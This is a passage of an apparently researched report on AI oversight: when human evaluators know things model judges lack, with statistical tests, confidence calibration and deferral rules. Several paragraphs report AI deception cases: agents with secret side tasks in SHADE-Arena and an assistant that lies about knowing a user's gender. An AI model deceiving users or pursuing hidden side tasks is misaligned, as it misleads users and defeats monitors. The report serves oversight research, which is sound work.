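Even if the AI review is usually better, a human reviewer may notice things it misses. In the Nature-family comparison, a single AI reviewer raised 27.1% of the points that a given human reviewer raised, and a second human reviewer raised 25.8%. Much of the difference between a person and a model may therefore be the ordinary difference between any two reviewers, and a journal could add variety by recruiting another person. A second AI reviewer would probably add less. King and Worthington did not measure whether the AI's suggestions led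 to better papers, and rapidPeer asks reviewers to help the author, which is different from deciding whether a paper is sound enough to publish.

### Simple perception

Models that can review a scientific paper still make mistakes that a child might not. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects 544 questions that test for such mistakes. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many in the foreground have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and four closely related versions of each question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with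 visual perception than with text.

Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries, so the scores do not show how often models fail at simple checks in general. Still, a failure rate of a few per cent matters if a developer uses a model to check thousands of screenshots from an agent. The top models solved every group of related questions at least some of the time, so they had the ability but used it unreliably. Asking a model the same question several times could therefore catch some of these failures without a human.

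Counting seems to be a more persistent weakness. On *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, models' accuracy at counting ranged from 4.6% to 27.5%, so a second model would be little use for checking another model's counts.

Models can do better than people on some visual questions. On *FlowBench* (2026), which tests spatial reasoning, GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 94.2% of questions about relations, such as which object is closer to another, and people answered 87.2%. The gap was wider on questions about whether objects lie within a certain distance, where the model scored 85.6% and people scored 71.3%. People also had trouble when a movement changed the right answer, getting 68.5% of those questions right, compared with 84% when the movement made no difference. People and models answered different subsets of the questions, so the comparison is rough. On this evidence, a developer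 checking photographs from a warehouse robot might ask a person how many boxes are on the shelf, and a model whether the robot passed too close to the shelf.

### Preferences and private context

People have authority over their own preferences, so if the question is whether a resident's daughter finds a fee letter cold, her reaction settles it. Xu and colleagues extend this argument to judgements about whether a model's behaviour matches what people intended.

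A paid rater has no such authority and has to guess, as a model does. Attune tests how well strangers guess, and its raters did no better than chance, so being human gave them no visible advantage. When the raters and Sonnet disagreed, the raters were right more often about nearly identical replies, by 42 to 25, but Sonnet was right more often about the others, by 75 to 28.

Missing context may explain some of the failure, since the raters and the models did not see all of the earlier conversation. In one item, a user asks for research on the harmful effects of music on hormones. Two replies make the same four points, but one ends by asking whether the effects resemble what the user saw in a movie. The user preferred that reply. Sonnet and Gemini picked the other one, and Sonnet explained that the question about the movie seemed out of place without prior context. Presumably the user had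 mentioned a movie earlier. All three unaided raters, who had no more context than the models, picked the reply the user preferred, but each reported only 50% confidence.

The daughter's authority has limits too. She knows whether the letter upsets her, but she isn't an authority on the loan and may prefer a version that understates the cost of the roof. If a developer asks her only which letter she likes better, her answer will mix her reaction to the tone with her belief about the loan. The developer can avoid this by asking about each separately.

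People probably have their clearest advantage in knowing private facts, such as the closure of the hardship fund, but experiments like these can hardly measure it. Shi and colleagues used only items that a rater, a model and a reference key could each answer independently, which would exclude a fact that only the nursing home's manager knows. The scores may therefore understate what people can contribute when they work inside the organisation whose outputs they check.

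This advantage can also disappear quickly. Once the manager tells the model that the fund has closed, the model can check every future letter for mentions of it, more consistently than the manager would. But the manager first has to realise that the model lacks this information, and people rarely write down what everyone around them takes for granted.

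## Testing whether one evaluator adds knowledge the other lacks

A manager who knows that the hardship fund has closed may still be a poor checker overall. If the manager also misremembers prices and misses the mistake in the loan, a model with a search engine will score higher on almost any set of test sentences. A developer could conclude that the manager is the weaker evaluator, but not that the model does not need the manager. The opportunity, the share of items that only the human gets right, does not show whether the model needs the manager either, because the human gets some of those items right by luck.

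*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) constructs a case in which the less accurate evaluator knows more. The outcome is the sum of two quantities plus some noise. An algorithm receives only the first quantity and makes the best possible use of it. A human expert sees both, but notices only whether each is above or below zero, and adds noise of their own. In simulations, the algorithm's average squared error was 1.33 and the expert's was 2.67, or 1.92 after the best possible rescaling of the expert's forecasts. Yet the expert's forecasts contain some information about the second quantity, which no algorithm can learn from data that leaves it out. The developer could safely drop an expert who knew only the first quantity, but that expert would also do badly, so it is difficult to tell the two experts apart.

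### Swapping judgements between similar cases

Alur and colleagues devised a test for this, called ExpertTest. It requires past cases for which the developer has the information the model received, the human's judgement and the right answer. The developer then takes four steps:

1. Pair up cases that look identical, or nearly so, to the model.
2. Toss a coin for each pair, and on heads swap the human's two judgements.
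3. Count the human's errors in the shuffled data and compare them with the original number.
4. Repeat the shuffling many times. The p-value is roughly the share of shuffles in which the human makes fewer errors than in the original data, with ties settled by a coin toss.

If the human knows nothing useful beyond what the model received, the human's two judgements in a pair are interchangeable, so swapping them should remove errors as often as it adds them. If swapping nearly always adds errors, the human was telling apart cases that look the same to the model.

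Suppose the nursing home's model checks 14 statements against the home's website and marks them all true. The statements form seven pairs, and the two statements in each pair look alike on the website. In four pairs, one statement is about a service that still runs and the other is about a service that has closed, and the manager knows which is which. The other three pairs are about prices. All six are correct, but the manager is thinking of last year's list and marks them all false.

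| Pairs | Manager | Model | Effect of swapping the manager's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 pairs of services | 8 of 8 right | 4 of 8 right | Two new errors per pair |
| 3 pairs of prices | 0 of 6 right | 6 of 6 right | None |
| Total | 8 of 14 right | 10 of 14 right | |

The manager scores 57% and the model 71%. Swaps within the price pairs change nothing, because the manager gave the same answer to both statements in each pair. The coin tosses for the four service pairs can fall in 16 ways. Fifteen of them add errors, and the other, which swaps no pair, leaves the number of errors unchanged. Counting that tie as half gives a p-value of 1/32, or about 3%. The manager therefore very probably knows something the model doesn't, despite being less accurate.

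Alur and colleagues found the same pattern among real doctors. They studied 3,617 patients who came to the emergency rooms of three hospitals with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors had to decide whether to admit each patient or send them home. Hospitals can also use the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which estimates the risk from nine facts such as blood pressure, pulse and liver disease. The researchers counted an admission as right if the patient later needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days or returned after being discharged. The doctors were right about 55% of patients. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right for 60%, and a threshold of 7 would have been right for 79%. Part of the gap reflects the doctors' caution, since they admitted 99% of the patients who needed it, whereas the threshold of 7 would have admitted only 73%.

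The researchers then formed 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine facts. Swapping the doctors' decisions would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed errors in two (p < 0.001). Each harmful swap creates one wrong admission and one wrong discharge, so the result holds however a hospital weighs the two kinds of mistake. The doctors may, for example, have asked patients about blood thinners, which can make bleeding worse but do not count towards the score.

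In the other 956 pairs, swapping made no difference. The tiny p-value is therefore strong evidence that the doctors knew something extra, but not that they often used it well. A high p-value is just as easy to misread. With only 100 pairs, the researchers got 0.061, and a hospital that stopped there might have concluded that its doctors added nothing.

In oversight, two long answers or agent transcripts are almost never identical, so a developer can instead pair items on which the model gave the same verdict with the same confidence. When Alur and colleagues paired patients by their score alone, swaps added errors in 36 of 1,000 pairs and removed them in three. Pairing by the model's output supports a weaker conclusion, though, because it shows only that the human adds something to this model's output. Another model might extract the same information from the same inputs.

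### Cases that a class of models cannot tell apart

*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) offers a compromise between demanding identical inputs and testing against a single model. The developer chooses a class of models, such as all those they could realistically deploy, and sorts the cases into groups within which no model in the class has much power to predict the outcome. A model may estimate correctly that 70% of the cases in a group are positive, but it can do little to predict which ones.

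The definition uses covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together, negative when one tends to be high while the other is low, and zero when there is no such trend. Let *Y* be the right answer and *f*(*X*) a model's prediction from the input *X*. A group is *α*-indistinguishable if the covariance of *f*(*X*) and *Y* within the group lies between −*α* and *α* for every model *f* in the class. The developer then measures the covariance of *Y* with the human's judgement, *H*, in the same group. If this covariance is clearly nonzero, the human can partly separate cases that the models cannot.

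The main theorem gives the size of the resulting gain. Within each group, the developer fits a straight line, *a* + *bH*, that predicts the right answer from the human's judgement. For every model *f* in the class,

E[(*Y* − *a* − *bH*)²] + 4 Cov(*Y*, *H*)² ≤ E[(*Y* − *f*(*X*))²] + 2*α*

where E is the average over the group. In words, the line's squared error is lower than any model's by at least four times the squared covariance, minus a small allowance of 2*α*.

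Suppose the models cannot tell apart the answers in a group of 100, of which 50 are correct, so *α* is 0. Their best option is to give every answer a 50% chance of being correct, for an average squared error of 0.25. A human approves 35 of the correct answers and 15 of the incorrect ones. The covariance is 0.35 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.10, so the theorem guarantees an improvement of at least 0.04. The fitted line gives approved answers a 70% chance and rejected ones a 30% chance, and its squared error is 0.21, exactly 0.04 lower. A human who was wrong just as reliably would be equally useful, because the fitted line would give the answers they rejected the higher chance.

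A second theorem covers models that give yes/no answers. If in every group some model in the class could account for everything the human's judgement reveals about the truth, the absolute value of the covariance could not exceed the square root of *α*/2. With *α* at 0.005, that limit is 0.05. A covariance of 0.10 would therefore prove that, in at least one group, no model in the class could account for everything the human's judgement reveals.

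Alur, Raghavan and Shah applied the method to 500 chest X-rays and eight leading models from a public competition. The task was to detect atelectasis, a partial or complete collapse of the lung. The majority view of five radiologists was treated as the correct answer, and three other radiologists were the human evaluators. Across all the X-rays, neither the radiologists nor the models were clearly better. All eight models answered yes on 148 X-rays (29.6%), so their answers could not distinguish the patients in this group who had atelectasis from those who did not. The three radiologists correctly ruled out atelectasis in 43%, 48% and 19% of the patients in this group who did not have it.

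The radiologists also cleared some patients who did have atelectasis. The published percentages imply that 106 of the 148 patients had it and 42 did not. The first radiologist cleared 18 patients correctly and 17 wrongly, so replacing the models' verdicts with this radiologist's would have reduced the errors by just one. The second cleared 20 correctly and 29 wrongly, so the same replacement would have added nine errors. Both radiologists still supplied information. Of the patients the first radiologist cleared, 51% were free of atelectasis, compared with 28% of the whole group. That difference justifies lowering the estimated risk or ordering another test, but it is hardly enough to overturn the models' verdict. A developer who routes whole items to one evaluator or the other would lose most of this information.

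The result also counts against the shortcut of having several models judge each item and showing people only the items on which the models disagree. Under that rule, no radiologist would have seen any of the 148 X-rays. But the comparison may make the radiologists look better than they are, since other radiologists supplied the right answers and may share their habits. It also uses only yes/no answers. If the models had reported probabilities, a stricter threshold might have cleared some of the same patients.

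*Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to the same emergency-room patients. Sorting 2,893 of them by the nine facts had produced 669 groups, most with only a handful of members. This method sorted them into seven groups that simple decision trees could not separate further. The doctors' decisions still carried information within these groups. But adding the decisions to predictions for 724 other patients reduced the average squared error only from 0.1442 to 0.1362, which could be chance.

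A more selective use of the doctors looked better. One policy left the decision to them only in the group of patients where their judgement helped most, and automated the other 86% of decisions. It admitted 53.6% of the patients who did not need to stay, compared with 77.0% for the doctors. It also admitted 97.4% of those who did need to stay, below the 99% that clinical guidelines expect. So even when people's extra knowledge hardly changes the average result, a developer who knows where it helps can save them a good deal of work, though this policy fell short on safety.

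### What the extra knowledge is worth

To decide whether a second evaluator is worth paying for, a developer needs an amount. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, define one. Let *R* be the average payoff that an ideal decision-maker could achieve with a given set of information. If *D* is one evaluator's judgements and *V* is the other's, the complementary value of *V* is

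*R*(*D* and *V*) − *R*(*D*)

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) uses the same difference and calls it marginal value. To estimate it, the developer trains one statistical model to predict the right answer from the human's judgements alone, and a second to predict it from the human's and the AI's together. The developer then makes the best decision that each prediction supports and compares the average payoffs. This should be done on cases that neither statistical model was trained on, since the second could otherwise look better just by memorising more. Reversing the roles gives the value the human adds to the AI, which matters more for oversight when the AI is the stronger evaluator. For another chest X-ray task, Guo and colleagues used blood tests as the right answer, so that radiologists were not marked against other radiologists' opinions.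 The radiologists' reports added value to each of five AI models, and each model added value to the reports.

Two evaluators together can be worth much more than the sum of their separate values. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people, and their errors are independent. If one of them flags a patient, the chance of disease is only 6.5%. If both do, it is 83.1%. If the hospital treats patients only when the chance exceeds 50%, neither evaluator alone would ever change a decision, so each is worth nothing without the other. The same would apply to two monitors watching for rare sabotage by an AI agent, provided that their false alarms were independent.

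People may gain much less than these maximum amounts. Guo and colleagues had 421 people estimate house prices, then revise their estimates after seeing an AI's. The researchers built two AI models with nearly equal average errors, 14.30% and 14.51%. The first used two facts about each house that the researchers had disguised so people could not interpret them, and the second used only facts that people understood. The first model's complementary value was 4.61 percentage points of error and the second's was 2.00. But people's errors fell by 6.24 points with the first model and 5.96 with the second, a much smaller difference. (Both reductions exceed the complementary values because the researchers calculated those values after statistically correcting people's systematic errors.) When the display also highlighted where the AI's extra information came from, errors fell by 6.94 points with the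 first model and 5.31 with the second.

### How a better model can add less

Since equally accurate models can differ in what they add, a more accurate model can also add less. Suppose evaluators estimate how much damage an agent's plan would do, and there are five equally reliable clues. An estimate based on *n* clues has an average squared error of 1/(1 + *n*). The human uses clues 1 to 4. An older model uses only clue 5, which the human lacks. A newer model uses clues 3, 4 and 5, so the only clues it gains over the older model are ones the human already has. Each evaluator reports a single number, and the developer combines the two numbers as well as possible.

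| Evaluator | Error alone | Error combined with the human | Marginal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.200 | – | – |
| Older model | 0.500 | 0.167 | 0.033 |
| Newer model | 0.250 | 0.182 | 0.018 |

The newer model makes half the error of the older one but adds only about half as much to what the human knows. Its estimate is an average of three clues, two of which the human had already used. The new clue therefore counts for only a third of the estimate, and the developer cannot fully separate it from the other two.

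The figures follow from a formula by Amin and colleagues. Let *λ* be the share of the model's clues that the human already has, and let *m* and *h* be the number of clues that the model and the human use. The model is then worth as much to the human as this many new clues:

(1 − *λ*)² / (1/*m* − *λ*²/*h*)

For the older model this comes to 1. For the newer one, *λ* is 2/3 and the result is 0.5, so the combined error is 1/(1 + 4 + 0.5), or 0.182. If the newer model reported its estimate from clue 5 separately, the model's marginal value would return to 0.033. A developer may therefore gain more by having a model list its evidence than by replacing it with a more accurate one that gives only a verdict.

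Amin and colleagues also prove that, if the overlap stays the same, a stronger model always adds more to a human who uses it perfectly. They expect overlap to remain fairly stable within a field as long as new models draw on the same kinds of information. This assumes that models pick up new clues at random from a fixed pool. Training that rewards a model for agreeing with human raters could plausibly violate that assumption by steering the model towards what the raters already notice.

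### What the tests require

All these methods depend on correct reference answers, and wrong ones can hide the knowledge the developer is looking for. If an outside fact-checker writes the answers from the nursing home's website, and the website still lists the hardship fund, the manager's correct judgement that the fund has closed would count as an error. In monitoring, the correct answer may also be unavailable, because when a person blocks an agent's plan, nobody finds out whether it would have done harm.

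Without right answers, a developer can still measure how often the human and the AI agree, but this guarantees much less. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) considers a decision-maker who does not know how closely the AI's predictions follow the truth. If the predictions are at least somewhat informative and their errors do not tend to coincide with the human's, the decision-maker can use them in a way that is certain to help. If the errors do tend to coincide, the AI must be more accurate, or the human less accurate, for help to be certain. Byun and Wilder found that the errors of people and language models did tend to coincide on forecasting and social-science questions. Telling the models to focus on factors that others might have missed reduced the overlap but did not reliably remove it.

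Any finding also applies only to the models and inputs that the developer tested. In another experiment by Alur, Raghavan and Shah, people looked at photographs of groups who had attempted an escape-room puzzle and guessed which groups had succeeded. An algorithm made the same predictions from 33 features of each photograph, such as the number of people and their ages. The algorithm was right 72.2% of the time and the best-trained people 67.3%, but people's guesses contained information that no simple decision tree could extract from those features. A current model given the photograph itself might detect whatever the people noticed. The emergency-room doctors might also lose some of their advantage if the hospital gave its algorithm a list of each patient's medicines.

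A developer who changes models therefore has to repeat the test, but can reuse the human judgements and the right answers if people judged the items without the old model's help and the new model did not see those answers in training. The developer then has to produce only the new model's outputs and the pairs or groups based on them.

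## Whether models and people know what they do not know

A developer can test who knows what on past items that already have right answers to check against. But a router has to choose an evaluator for a new item before anyone knows the answer, so it needs a signal that an evaluator lacks the knowledge to judge that item. The usual signal is some measure of confidence.

### How to measure confidence

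The simplest measure is stated confidence. The developer asks the model for a verdict and the probability that the verdict is right. A model's answers vary between tries, so Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-5-mini's stated confidence over the tries that gave its most common answer.

Repeated tries provide another signal. If a model marks the nursing home's loan calculation as wrong in four of five tries, its agreement score is 80%, whatever confidence it states.

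Free-text answers need an extra step, because a model can word the same answer in many ways. Suppose the developer asks five times for each resident's monthly share of the loan and gets "$83", "83 dollars", "about $83", "$100" and "$100 a month". A program groups the answers that mean the same thing, which leaves one group with three-fifths of the answers and another with two-fifths. The entropy of the groups measures how scattered the answers are:

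*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

where *p* is the share of answers in each group and Σ adds up the groups. Here the entropy is 0.97 bits. It would be 0 if all five answers agreed and 2.32 if all five differed. Dividing 0.97 by 2.32 and subtracting the result from 1 gives a confidence of 0.58. Entropy carries a little more information than the agreement score, which would be 60% whether or not the two minority answers matched. If they had differed, the entropy would have risen to 1.37.

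A probe reads a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, rather than its written output. The developer records the activations for many answers, labels each answer right or wrong, and trains a small classifier to predict the label from the activations. Shi and colleagues did this with Qwen3.5-9B, a small model whose internals anyone can inspect. Their probes read the activations at the end of each answer, halfway through the model's layers. They also trained an add-on to the model that rereads the question, the reasoning and the answer, then estimates the chance that the answer is right. Companies keep the internals of most leading models private, so only they can use these methods on those models.

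People can state their confidence too. Xu and colleagues gave raters a slider from 0 to 100, and Shi and colleagues used a five-point scale. When several people judge an item, the developer can also count how many agree. This measure is coarse with three raters, because on a yes/no question they can only split two to one or agree unanimously.

### Calibration and discrimination

A model that is right on 70% of items and reports 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated but useless for routing, because a rule that sends low-confidence items to a person would send either all of them or none. Routing requires scores that separate right answers from wrong ones, a property called discrimination. Researchers often measure it by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than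 chance, and 1 is perfect.

Suppose three models judge the same 100 items and all get the same 70 right. They get 45 of the 50 easy items right and 25 of the 50 hard ones.

| Model | Confidence on easy items | Confidence on hard items | Average calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 70% | 0 points | 0.50 |
| B | 90% | 50% | 0 points | 0.74 |
| C | 99% | 95% | 27 points | 0.74 |

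With Model B, a router can send the 50 hard items to a person, who sees 25 of the model's 30 errors. The person also sees 25 right answers and may change some of them to wrong ones. Model C is badly overconfident, but its confidence ranks the items in the same order as Model B's, so a router that sends the person every item with confidence below 97% would do equally well.

Rescaling can turn Model C into Model B. The developer compares past scores with how often the answers were right, and learns to read 99% as 90% and 95% as 50%. Rescaling cannot help Model A, because it scores every item 70%, and any formula would give every item the same new score.

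Platt rescaling does the conversion with an S-shaped curve:

corrected score = 1 / (1 + e^−(*as* + *b*))

Here *s* is the original score, and the developer chooses *a* and *b* to best fit the labelled items. If *a* is positive, the items keep their order, so AUROC does not change.

Isotonic rescaling replaces scores with the accuracy observed on labelled items, without assuming any particular curve. It never gives a higher original score a lower corrected one. Suppose answers scored 0.7 were right 70% of the time, and an equal number scored 0.8 were right only 60% of the time. The method merges the two groups and gives both 65%. Merging creates ties, which can slightly raise or lower AUROC.

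The deception tasks used by Xu and colleagues show the limits of rescaling. Platt rescaling cut the average calibration error of GPT-5-mini's agreement score from 25.5 points to 5.2, but left its AUROC unchanged at 0.514, barely above the chance level of 0.5.

Rescaling can improve discrimination if the developer fits a separate curve for each kind of task. If a model reports 90% confidence on both trivia and deception but is right far more often on trivia, separate curves will move the deception items down the list. The order within each kind of task doesn't improve. Calibration also matters when a router compares two evaluators, since a rater's 80% and a model's 80% should mean the same thing. But Peng and colleagues proved that such comparisons can fail even when both are calibrated.

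### How well confidence separates right from wrong

Shi and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.73 for Claude Sonnet 4.6's stated confidence, 0.68 for Gemini 3 Flash Preview's, and 0.64 for agreement among the three raters. All three are better than chance, but even Sonnet's confidence would be higher for a wrong answer than for a right one about a quarter of the time.

Results for GPT-5-mini varied much more with the task. Xu and colleagues found an AUROC of about 0.80 on 191 questions from eight collections, and the model got 39.8% of the questions right. On the 306 items in the three deception collections, they tried 39 ways of calculating and rescaling confidence, and the best reached an AUROC of only 0.52.

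Mixing collections can distort such figures. A model that gives high confidence on easy trivia and low confidence on expert-level science will get a high AUROC on a mixture of the two, even if its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones within either. The 0.80 therefore probably overstates how useful the signal would be to a developer with only one kind of item to route. Mixing can also hide calibration errors. After rescaling, Shi and colleagues found average errors of 4 to 9 points over all their datasets together, but 14 to 18 points within single datasets.

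Mixing collections can also hide a useful signal, so the result on deception does not prove that confidence was uninformative within each collection. Shi and colleagues tested Qwen on two of the same three collections and scored each separately. Agreement across five tries had an average AUROC of 0.62, which is weak but above chance.

### Confidently wrong answers

Confidence is often least useful for finding the errors a router most needs to find. For example, a model that relies on the nursing home's outdated web page may conclude on every try that the hardship fund is open, which gives it an agreement score of 100%. The model is uncertain only if something in its information or reasoning suggests otherwise.

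Deception tasks produce many confident errors. GPT-5-mini was right on only 59.4% of the transcripts in SHADE-Arena, which show agents with secret side tasks, yet its confidence remained high. Qwen gave the same verdict in all five tries on 62% of these transcripts, and its agreement score had an AUROC of just 0.56.

In one item from Liar's Bench, an assistant tells a user that "my demographic" is statistically less likely to have eating disorders, which assumes that the user is male. When asked directly about the user's gender, it replies that it has no information. Sonnet gave a 95% probability that the second reply was honest. All three unaided raters correctly called it deceptive, but with confidence of 0%, 75% and 50%. A router that followed the more confident side would have kept Sonnet's mistake.

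Confidence can also fail as a routing signal when both sides are certain. On 39 unsafe household tasks, Sonnet wrongly accepted the task in all five tries, and all three raters refused it. Agreement was 100% on both sides, so the router could not use it to choose the raters over Sonnet.

Xu and colleagues suggest that probes might detect confident errors, and the trained add-on that Shi and colleagues tested gives this idea some support. On the two deception collections, its average AUROC was 0.73, compared with 0.62 for agreement. It also needs only one answer instead of five. But across all five collections that the researchers could score, it led by only 0.73 to 0.70, a difference that could be due to chance. Its score fell by 0.14 without the model's reasoning, so much of the useful evidence seems to be there.

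The ordinary probes had less of an advantage. Shi and colleagues compared them with other signals on the Brier score, the average squared gap between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. After Platt rescaling, the linear probe scored 0.184 and the best signal calculated from the model's answers scored 0.187, a difference that hardly justifies building a probe.

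A much better signal may still be possible. Shi and colleagues predicted whether each of Qwen's answers was right from whether its other four answers to the same question were right, and got an AUROC of 0.86. No router could use this method, because it requires the correct answers, but the result shows that Qwen mostly fails on the same questions each time, a pattern that a signal could in principle detect. Agreement covers 55% of the distance from chance to 0.86, and the trained add-on covers 63%.

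### Why a model is unsure

Low confidence can have causes other than missing knowledge. In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) built 539 sets of three related questions to separate these causes. One question in each set had a single right answer, so uncertainty would come from gaps in the model's knowledge. Another question, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War," had several right answers. The third left out essential information, so the only good response was to ask what the user meant.

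One study tested 16 confidence measures on five models. It measured how much the quality of the remaining answers improved as the least confident ones were discarded, on a scale from 0 for discarding at random to 1 for discarding perfectly. On questions with one right answer, stated confidence scored 0.61 and entropy over groups of equivalent answers scored 0.59. On questions with several right answers, stated confidence fell to 0.26 and entropy to 0.43.

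A model looks less sure than it should when a question has several right answers. If it is asked to name a side in the English Civil War and says the Royalists half the time and the Parliamentarians the other half, its agreement score is only 50%, although it is never wrong. A router that sent this question to a person would waste the person's time.

Ambiguous questions make a model look too sure. The models tested almost never asked for clarification. They picked one meaning and answered confidently, and their measured uncertainty was lower than on questions they got wrong. If a model judge has to check the claim that fees rise "next month" but does not know the date of the letter, it may assume a month and report high confidence. Sending the claim to an accountant would not help, because the missing fact is the date.

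So a developer cannot tell from a single confidence score whether to find an expert, ask whoever wrote the question, or leave the answer alone. Goloburda and colleagues tested only factual questions and left out models that reason at length before answering, so these effects may be larger or smaller for current model judges.

When a model doesn't know something, a person may not know it either. Shi and colleagues looked at items on which no more than three of Sonnet's five answers agreed. When the raters and Sonnet disagreed on questions about culture, the raters were right 33 times and Sonnet 17 times. On the reasoning problems, Sonnet was right 17 times and the raters 11 times. Low agreement among Sonnet's answers was therefore a good reason to ask a person about the culture questions but not about the reasoning problems.

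### People's knowledge of their own limits

In the data from Xu and colleagues, raters' confidence was less informative than GPT-5-mini's. The raters' original confidence had a Brier score of 0.253, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have got by reporting 50% every time. Rescaling their confidence improved the score to 0.222, which is 11% better than reporting their average accuracy on every item. The model's rescaled confidence scored 19% better than reporting its average accuracy on every item.

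Agreement among people can mislead for the same reason that agreement among a model's answers can. On some logic puzzles, two of the three raters answered "unknown" to every part. Their wrong answers agreed with each other more than Sonnet's correct answers did.

*Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2022) reports the best-known experiment on whether people can use their self-knowledge to divide work. Combined performance rose when an AI delegated to people, but not when people delegated to the AI. The details below come from the working-paper version, *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*.

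In August 2018, 449 people recruited online each sorted 100 photographs of everyday objects and animals, choosing among ten categories for each. Some worked alone. Others could delegate a photograph to an AI, an image classifier from Google that gives every category a score. They knew the AI's overall accuracy but not its answer. Everyone earned five cents for each correct answer, including those the AI gave for them.

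For the condition in which the AI delegated, the researchers paired the classifier with each of 146 people who had sorted all the photographs unaided. The person's answer counted if the classifier's top score was below 0.717, the average accuracy of people working alone. Otherwise, the classifier's answer counted.

| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People delegating to the AI | 74.0% |
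| AI alone | 77.0% |
| AI delegating to people | 87.0% |

People who could delegate gained 2.3 points, which might be chance, and they still did worse than the AI alone. When the AI delegated, it gained ten of the about 13 points that perfect routing would have added. Only three of the 146 pairs did worse than the AI alone. The researchers put this arrangement together after the experiment, so no participant received work from the AI. If they had, seeing only the difficult photographs might have tired them or made them try harder.

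A follow-up experiment with 453 people examined why people delegated badly. Participants rated their certainty about each photograph from 1 to 4. One group could delegate as they liked, another was advised to delegate every photograph they rated below 4, and for the last group the computer delegated those photographs automatically.

| Condition | Share delegated | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 13.1% | 74.8% |
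| Strategy explained | 34.2% | 76.7% |
| Strategy enforced | 33.5% | 77.5% |

Participants delegated far more once they knew the strategy, which suggests that they were willing to use the AI. But even with the strategy enforced, they did no better than the AI alone. Fügener and colleagues conclude that the problem was participants' poor knowledge of their own abilities. On photographs that at least 70% of unaided people had sorted correctly, average certainty rose with accuracy, which accounted for about 65% of the variation in certainty between photographs, compared with only 1% on harder photographs.

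The people in this experiment did know something about their limits. When those in the free-choice group kept a photograph for themselves, they were right 43% of the time at certainty 1 and 87% at certainty 4. Their certainty was unreliable mainly on hard photographs, where delegating well would help most.

Feedback did not fix the problem in a later study with 289 people. Participants who saw the right answer and the AI's answer after each photograph delegated 12.4% of the photographs, compared with 12.0% without feedback, and their accuracy barely changed. But accuracy in both groups was about 54%, far below that in the earlier studies, and the researchers note that others also saw poor performance from online workers during the pandemic. The result is therefore weak evidence against Berger and colleagues' suggestion that people need feedback to learn when to trust an AI.

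The AI delegated well because its confidence scores were informative. They averaged 0.769, and the AI got 77% of the photographs right. The scores remained useful when the researchers reduced the resolution of the photographs. The AI's accuracy fell to 54%, but delegating to people still raised accuracy by about nine points. A language model looking for deception may not have such informative scores, so the experiment does not show that an AI should always be the one to delegate.

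### Keeping track of who knows what

Confidence is an evaluator's estimate of whether its own answer is right, but routing also requires some idea of whether another evaluator would do better. People in groups often have some idea of who would. In the 1980s, the psychologist Daniel Wegner and colleagues used the term "transactive memory system" for the way couples and teams divide up what they remember and keep track of who knows what. For example, the nursing home's bookkeeper doesn't need to remember which services have closed if they remember to ask the manager.

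In *The GenAI Who Knew Too Little*, Meske, Hermanns and Brachten (2026) interviewed 14 people who regularly used generative AI at work to see whether such a system develops between a person and a model. It developed mostly on the workers' side, as they learned what the AI was good for. They tended to trust it to polish text whose content they had already checked, but some checked its scientific facts and quotations because they had found mistakes. What the AI picked up about a worker's knowledge lasted only for a single conversation. One worker said, "As soon as I go to a different chat, it's lost again."

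The workers also said that the AI waited for instructions, whereas a colleague who knew their expertise would come to them with questions. A model that does not know what the manager knows has no reason to ask the manager about the hardship fund. The study is small and relies on people's accounts of their work. Meske and colleagues did not measure whether a better record of expertise would have improved results, but they recommend that designers give AI systems a lasting record of their users' expertise.

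A developer could try to learn such a record from data. Shi and colleagues trained a version of Qwen to predict whether people would answer a question correctly. Its AUROC was 0.65 on the deception collections but only 0.52 on the two knowledge collections. Predicting an anonymous pool of raters is probably harder than predicting a colleague whose job everyone knows.

In a workplace, the record could start as a short list of who checks what, with the manager checking claims about current services and the accountant checking loan calculations. Because the list is organized by topic, the manager would check the hardship-fund sentence even when the model is completely sure the fund is open. But somebody has to think of that entry beforehand and change it when the manager leaves.

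## Learning a rule for when to defer

A developer with enough past items can train an algorithm to identify which items a human should judge, instead of writing a list of who checks what.

The oldest rule for when to defer uses only the model's confidence. The model answers when its confidence reaches a fixed threshold and rejects the item otherwise. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (Mao, 2025) traces the idea to C. K. Chow's 1957 and 1970 work on the trade-off between errors and rejections. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and *c* for every rejection, the best threshold is 1 − *c*. When *c* is 0.2, the model should answer only if it is at least 80% sure.

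A threshold rule, which hands a case to a human whenever the model is too uncertain, ignores whether the human would do any better. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, give the example of a model that is bad at detecting melanomas without pigment. The rule hands those cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer.

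### The optimal rule

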